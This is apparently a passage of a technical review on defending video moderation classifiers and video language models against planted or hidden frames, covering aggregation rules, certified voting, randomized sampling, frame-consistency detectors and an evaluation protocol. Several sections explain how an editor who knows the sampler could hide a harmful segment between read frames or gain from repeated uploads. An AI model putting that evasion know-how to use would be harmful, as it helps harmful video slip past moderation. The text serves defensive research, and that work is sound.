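### Rules between the mean and the maximum

The table compares five ways of combining 32 frame scores, with 0.99 for a violent frame and 0.02 for any other.

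| Rule | One violent frame | Four neighbouring violent frames | Four scattered violent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Median | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean of the top four | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Highest score that three neighbours all reach | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Only the rule requiring three neighbouring frames separates a continuous event from scattered planted frames, but it needs dense sampling. Sampling one frame per second takes four neighbouring frames from a 4-second segment. Sampling 32 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video takes only one or two from that segment, so it would never satisfy the rule.

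Requiring neighbouring frames to agree also reduces false alarms, but it helps less when errors persist from frame to frame. They often do, because a picture that misleads a classifier tends to stay on screen. Suppose a harmless video has 600 frames, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. If errors are independent, the chance of two neighbouring false alarms is 0.06%. If a false alarm on one frame has a 50% chance of continuing on the next, the chance is about 14%, compared with 26% for a false alarm when taking the maximum over frames under the same assumption.

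The rule works best with random sampling, because an editor who knows which frames the system will read can defeat it by planting just three. Suppose instead that the editor plants one frame in every second of a ten-minute, 25 fps video and the system reads one random frame per second. The system will almost certainly read some planted frames, but the chance that it reads three in a row is about 4%. A real 4-second event fills at least three whole seconds, so the system always reads three of its frames in a row.

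Taking the pixel-by-pixel median of neighbouring frames at the full frame rate, before classification, would remove a single planted frame from a still scene. It doesn't help against changes spread over the clip. In tests by Plinskiy and colleagues, classifiers were less accurate with a temporal median than with no defence under all seven reported attacks. Under I-FGSM, for example, accuracy was 3.8% with the median and 5.2% without it.

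*FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, trained a detector on attacked videos and combined the frame scores by taking their maximum. This did not make the detector more robust, which the paper attributes to weak attacks during training. A maximum passes the training signal through only the highest-scoring frame, so the other frames contribute little.

Video language models don't produce separate frame scores, but an operator can split a video into short windows and ask about each one. In an 8-second window read at one frame per second, a 4-second segment can supply half the frames instead of 3%. If the model overlooks harmful frames because they are a small share of its input, this should improve preservation. But a ten-minute video has 75 such windows, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per window would still flag 31% of harmless videos of that length.

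### A guarantee from votes on random subsets

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter a classifier's answer. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) derives one for images when an attacker may change a limited number of pixels. The proof works equally well if video frames replace pixels.

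The system draws many random subsets of k frames from the d frames of the video. It classifies each subset separately and returns the label with the most votes. If an editor replaces ρ frames, any subset that contains none of them looks the same as before and gets the same vote. The share of subsets that contain at least one replaced frame is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from d. No label's share of the votes can change by more than Δ.

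If each vote uses 10 of the 300 frames and an editor replaces 5 of the 300, Δ is 0.157. In the worst case, 15.7% of all votes move from the top label to the runner-up, so the top label is safe if its lead exceeds 2Δ, or 0.314. With two labels, it needs more than 65.7% of the votes. The guarantee holds for any five frames and any replacements, even if the editor knows the classifier's weights.

There are far too many subsets to try, so the system estimates the shares from a sample and must allow for sampling error. To establish that a true share is above 65.7% with 99.9% confidence, about 81 of 100 votes must agree, or about 700 of 1,000.

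Smaller subsets are less likely to contain a planted frame, but they also give the classifier less information. On 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi's classifier was right about 32% of the time when each vote used 5 pixels and 97% when each used 45. With 45 pixels, its answer for the median picture was guaranteed to stay the same if an attacker changed up to 8 pixels.

Voting also takes a lot of computation. If each of 100 votes uses ten frames, the system has to process 1,000 frames from a video that has only 300. It can encode each frame once and reuse the result, but it still has to run the rest of the model 100 times. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of this family of methods.

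### Why the certificate permits missed events

The guarantee that makes planted frames harmless can also make the classifier miss short events. Suppose the 300 frames come from a five-minute video sampled at one frame per second, and four consecutive frames show violence. Only 12.7% of the subsets contain any of those four frames. Even if the classifier recognises violence in all of those subsets, "no violence" wins by 87.3% to 12.7%. That lead of 0.746 is far above the required 0.314, so the method certifies the wrong answer as robust.

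Changing the settings doesn't avoid this. If four frames of a harmless video are replaced with violent ones, the certificate guarantees that the label won't change. With ten frames per vote, an event must fill at least 20 of the 300 frames before most subsets contain any of it, and the certificate can cover at most 19 replaced frames, even with unanimous votes. With 30 frames per vote, the event must fill at least 7 frames, and the certificate can cover at most 6.

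An operator can favour one kind of error by changing the share of votes a label needs. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), a certificate for malware detectors, uses adjustable thresholds because attackers want malicious files to pass as harmless and seldom want the reverse. Most uploaders likewise don't want their own videos flagged. But planted frames are a serious threat to a search engine, because a false label can bring a video more viewers.

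A system that flags a video when 10% of the votes report violence would ignore three planted frames, which appear in 9.7% of the subsets, and flag a four-frame event, which appears in 12.7%. But the margin is so small that if the classifier also wrongly reports violence in 1% of the harmless subsets, three planted frames are enough to pass the threshold. Telling 9.7% from 12.7% reliably also takes well over 1,000 votes.

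### Insertions and deletions

Levine and Feizi's certificate compares two inputs position by position. A single insertion near the start of a video shifts nearly every frame, so it counts as hundreds of changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) solves this by counting subsets of frames instead of positions. Inserting frames adds new subsets but leaves every old one intact, while deleting frames only removes subsets. The table applies the paper's conditions to the same example, with 10 of 300 frames per vote.

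| Change to five frames | Lead the top label needs |
|---|---|
| Replaced | 0.314 |
| Inserted | 0.183 |
| Deleted | 0.157 |

Replacement is the hardest case because it removes old votes and adds new ones.

The conditions for insertions and deletions hold only if the classifier receives the chosen frames in order and nothing that depends on their original positions. Gemini and Qwen3-VL also receive timestamps. An inserted frame would change the timestamps of all later frames, so the same subset of original frames would no longer give the model the same input.

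The guarantee also holds only if the 300 frames are every frame in the video. If they are a one-per-second sample of a longer file, inserting one frame near the start changes nearly every later frame in the sample, so the system has to draw its subsets from the full sequence.

*RS-Del* uses a different kind of random subset, in which the system deletes each element of a sequence independently with a fixed probability p. An edit to one element has no effect on a vote that deletes the element. All r edited elements disappear from a vote with probability pʳ, so the confidence in a label falls by at most 1 − pʳ. If the votes give the label a share μ and the threshold is ν, the label is safe as long as

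pʳ ≥ 1 + ν − μ.

The guarantee covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. If each frame is deleted with probability 29/30, which keeps ten of 300 frames on average, a label with 90% of the votes and a threshold of 50% is safe against 15 edits. Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested the method on computer programs, where it guaranteed a correct answer for 91% of files against edits to 128 bytes. They didn't test it on video.

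### Certificates tested on video

Wang, Fu and colleagues tested their method on short video clips of people expressing emotions. Each clip had 108 frames and a soundtrack of 79,380 samples, and each of 100 votes used 5 frames and 1,000 sound samples. When an editor could replace eight frames and eight sound samples, the method guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the clips, while an adapted version of Levine and Feizi's method guaranteed none. With ten of each, the new method's figure fell to zero for replacements but stayed above 40% for insertions and above 60% for deletions.

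The fall to zero comes partly from the small number of votes. With ten frames and ten sound samples replaced, the top label needs a lead of about 0.93. At the confidence level used, even 100 unanimous votes can't establish a lead above 0.87. More votes would certify some of these clips but would take more computation.

The guarantee also covers very little in practice. Eight frames at 30 fps last 0.27 seconds, and eight sound samples are about 0.01% of the 79,380 in the soundtrack. The classifier also had to be trained on heavily subsampled clips, because its original training gave low accuracy on random subsets. An operator therefore can't add this kind of voting to an existing model without retraining it.

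*Smooth-Reduce* (2022) certifies video classifiers against small changes to the pixels, so its guarantee doesn't cover a frame that an editor has replaced entirely. It adds random noise and combines the results from overlapping stretches of 64 or 128 frames. Neither work covers long videos or video language models.

### Reading at unpredictable times

Choosing frames at random adds almost no computation, since the system reads no more of them than before. A single random starting point gives the best possible chance of catching one hidden segment, but if an editor plants frames at regular intervals, the system will sometimes read nearly all of them.

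Li and Wang (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities*, propose a remedy prompted by the 2017 tests of the service run by Google, where Li worked. Their sampler divides the video into intervals of length t and reads one frame from each. The first reading time is random, and each later one is the previous time plus t plus a small random shift. If a shift would carry the time past the edge of its interval, the sampler reflects it back inside.

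The sampler is still equally likely to read any moment of the video, and the gaps between readings stay close to t. The shifts accumulate, so later reading times become harder and harder to predict from an early one. Li and Wang prove that if foreign frames keep recurring through a video, the chance that the sampler misses them all falls exponentially with their total duration.

This theorem covers recurring footage and is of little use for a single short event. However, every moment is equally likely to be read, so the expected number of reads in a segment of length s is s/t. A segment shorter than the smallest possible gap between reads can contain at most one read, so the chance of reading it is also s/t. This is the best possible chance for a single short segment, and the method achieves it without the weakness of a single starting point.

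Small shifts take time to break up the sampling pattern. In Li and Wang's simplest example, the sampler reads one of two frames in each interval and switches between first and second with a set probability. If that probability is 10%, the correlation between reads takes four or five intervals to fall to about a third. More frequent switching breaks the pattern sooner but makes the gaps less even. On a large set of YouTube videos, switching slightly lowered a classifier's average precision. The labels described each video's general topic, and identifying a topic seldom depends on exactly which frames the system reads, so the drop could be larger for questions about movement.

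### What repeated uploads reveal

If a secret starting frame stays the same between uploads, an editor can work it out from the system's outputs, much as Hosseini and colleagues found which frames Google's service sampled. With 25 possible starting frames, five informative yes-or-no results are in principle enough to identify the right one.

Choosing a new random set of frames for each upload prevents this, because an editor can't use past answers to predict the next set. The method doesn't need to be secret, since knowing that every moment is equally likely to be sampled doesn't help an editor choose where to hide a segment.

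But sampling new random frames for each upload helps an editor who keeps trying, unless the operator links the copies. Suppose the system misses a segment 46.7% of the time and otherwise reports it. An editor who uploads the same file five times has a 96% chance that at least one copy passes. If the operator recognises the copies and blocks them all once any copy fails, the editor succeeds only if the system misses the segment all five times, which happens 2% of the time.

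The operator could instead compute the random draw from a secret key and the file's contents, so that identical files always get the same frames. This prevents an uploader from getting a new draw by resubmitting the same file, but changing a single pixel produces one. A fingerprint based on visual similarity would catch more copies, though an uploader can still disguise the video by cropping or mirroring it.

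### A cheap check of every frame

A small network can check every frame and pass suspicious ones to a larger model. This takes a moderate amount of computation. According to Li and Wang, the image classifier ResNet-101 needs 7.6 billion multiply-and-add operations for a small picture. A language model with seven billion parameters needs about seven billion per token, or 700 billion for a frame of 100 tokens. Running ResNet-101 on all 15,000 frames of a ten-minute, 25 fps video therefore takes about as much computation as processing 160 frames with the language model. This estimate leaves out decoding, the language model's image encoder and the additional computation for attention.

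This arrangement eases the tradeoff between catching short events and ignoring planted frames. The first stage can use the maximum, because a false alarm there only adds some computation. If it wrongly flags 1% of the frames, the larger model processes 150 harmless frames and can reject them. The total is then about 310 frames' worth of computation, roughly half of what processing one frame per second would require, and the system examines every frame at least briefly.

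The weak point is that the larger model never receives the harmful frames that the first stage misses. An editor can also insert many suspicious but harmless frames to fill the larger model's limited capacity and crowd out the harmful ones. A system that reaches its limit should therefore use more computation on the video or send it to a person, rather than silently drop the remaining frames.

Using separate models to select frames and to detect harm makes it less likely that one alteration defeats both. If each of two detectors misses 20% of harmful videos and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both, but if they always fail on the same videos, the second detector adds nothing. Models trained on similar data often share weaknesses, so an operator has to measure how often the models fail together. Cao and colleagues found that combining several selection scores gave only partial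 protection.

### Random checks of discarded frames

Checking a few of the frames the sampler rejected gives weak protection for any one video. In a ten-minute video, 32 extra frames at equal intervals from a random start have a 21% chance of catching a 4-second segment. Raising that chance to 90% takes 135 extra frames.

Such checks are more useful over many videos. If an account uploads 20 videos with one hidden segment each, the chance of catching at least one is 99%. The checks also show the operator how often the sampler discards harmful footage, which would otherwise go unnoticed. The checks work only if the choice of extra frames doesn't depend on the sampler's score. Otherwise, an alteration that hides a segment from the sampler may also hide it from the check.

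### Comparing neighbouring frames

Some detectors flag frames that don't fit their neighbours. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses optical flow to predict each frame from earlier ones, runs the real and predicted frames through the same network, and flags the real one if the outputs disagree. *PAT* (2021) describes a simpler detector that labels each frame separately and flags any whose label differs from those of the adjacent frames.

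Xiao and colleagues report detection in 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. If that is the time per frame, checking every frame of a ten-minute, 25 fps video would take 7.5 to 100 minutes on the same hardware. Running the detector only on sampled frames would take less time, but frames several seconds apart can't be predicted from one another.

Xiao and colleagues tested only perturbations too small for people to notice. A visible inserted segment is harder for such a detector to find, because each frame inside the segment fits its neighbours and the two edges look like ordinary cuts. A single planted frame is easier to find, because it differs from the frames on both sides while those two closely resemble each other. However, a camera flash produces the same pattern, and an editor can avoid the pattern by planting the frame next to a real cut.

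*PAT* trains a network to recognise altered frames and calls a video adversarial only if the network flags at least three, to allow for false positives. This threshold may let through the one-frame perturbations that fooled action classifiers. *PAT* scored an area under the curve of 94.2%, which is the chance that it rates a random altered video as more suspicious than a random clean one. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) notes that AdvIT detects attacks but doesn't recover the correct label. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) also tries to remove the perturbation after detecting it.

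Forensic tools look for edits more generally. Inserting, deleting or replacing frames leaves a break in the optical flow, as *Forensic Video Analytic Software* (2024) explains. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (2025) reports 83% accuracy for one method that uses such breaks. These tools suit surveillance footage best, because a fixed camera records continuously and any cut is suspicious, whereas most uploaded videos contain legitimate cuts.

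Even in the favourable case, these tools aren't accurate enough to be used alone. If one upload in 1,000 had been tampered with, and the detector misclassified 17% of tampered uploads and 17% of untampered ones, more than 99% of its alarms would be false. It would do less harm if an alarm only led the system to read more frames near each break, because a false alarm would then only add computation.

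### An evaluation protocol

A test of these measures must first specify the shortest event the system must catch, such as one lasting four seconds, and the longest video it must handle. Without both, a miss rate means little, because a 32-frame sample can't miss a four-second segment in a one-minute video but will nearly always miss it in an hour-long one. The test should also state how many frames an editor may plant. What the editor knows then determines where in the video the event goes.

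| What the editor knows | Where the test places the event |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the sampler | At random positions |
| The method but not the random draw | Where misses are most frequent over many draws |
| Exactly which frames the system will read | Between those frames, if it fits |
| Answers to a stated number of earlier uploads | Wherever those answers suggest |

When a sampler chooses frames by content, its choices also depend on the surrounding video, so the test needs many different backgrounds. The editor should also know about any defence. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that attacks designed without regard to a defence can make the defence look stronger than it is.

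Testers should choose the worst position with one set of random draws and measure the miss rate there with another, because the highest of 30 noisy estimates is usually too high. They should test each video with several draws to measure stability, and repeat the test a few times with identical frames to measure how much the output varies for other reasons. The question and the other model settings should stay the same throughout.

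The number of different videos matters more than the number of draws. It takes about 300 trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Drawing frames 300 times from one video shows this only for that video.

For every trial, the program should record which frames the system read and whether any came from the event. If the system reads at least one frame of the event in 533 of 1,000 trials and reports the event in 400 of those, omission accounts for 467 misses and suppression for 133. Coverage is then 53% and preservation is 75%. Better image recognition could recover at most the 133 suppressed events. If the system reports the event in trials where it read no frames of it, those answers are guesses, unless the sound or some visible trace revealed the event.

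Each test video also needs a matching version without the event, which the system should not flag. The share of these versions that it does flag is the false alarm rate, which shows whether a lower miss rate comes from better detection or from answering "yes" more often whether or not the event is present. A third version, with the permitted number of planted frames, tests their effect. Refusals to answer should be counted separately, since a refusal may protect a platform but doesn't show that the model detected anything.

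Evaluations should report missed events, false alarms and computation together for each setting, because an operator can improve any one of them by worsening another. The computation figures should include the frames decoded, the frames each model processes, the tokens and the time per video. Time matters most for content samplers and voting schemes, which may examine hundreds of frames but send only a few to the final model. Comparing them with uniform sampling at an equal number of final frames would hide this extra computation. A fairer comparison lets uniform sampling use the same total computation to process more frames.
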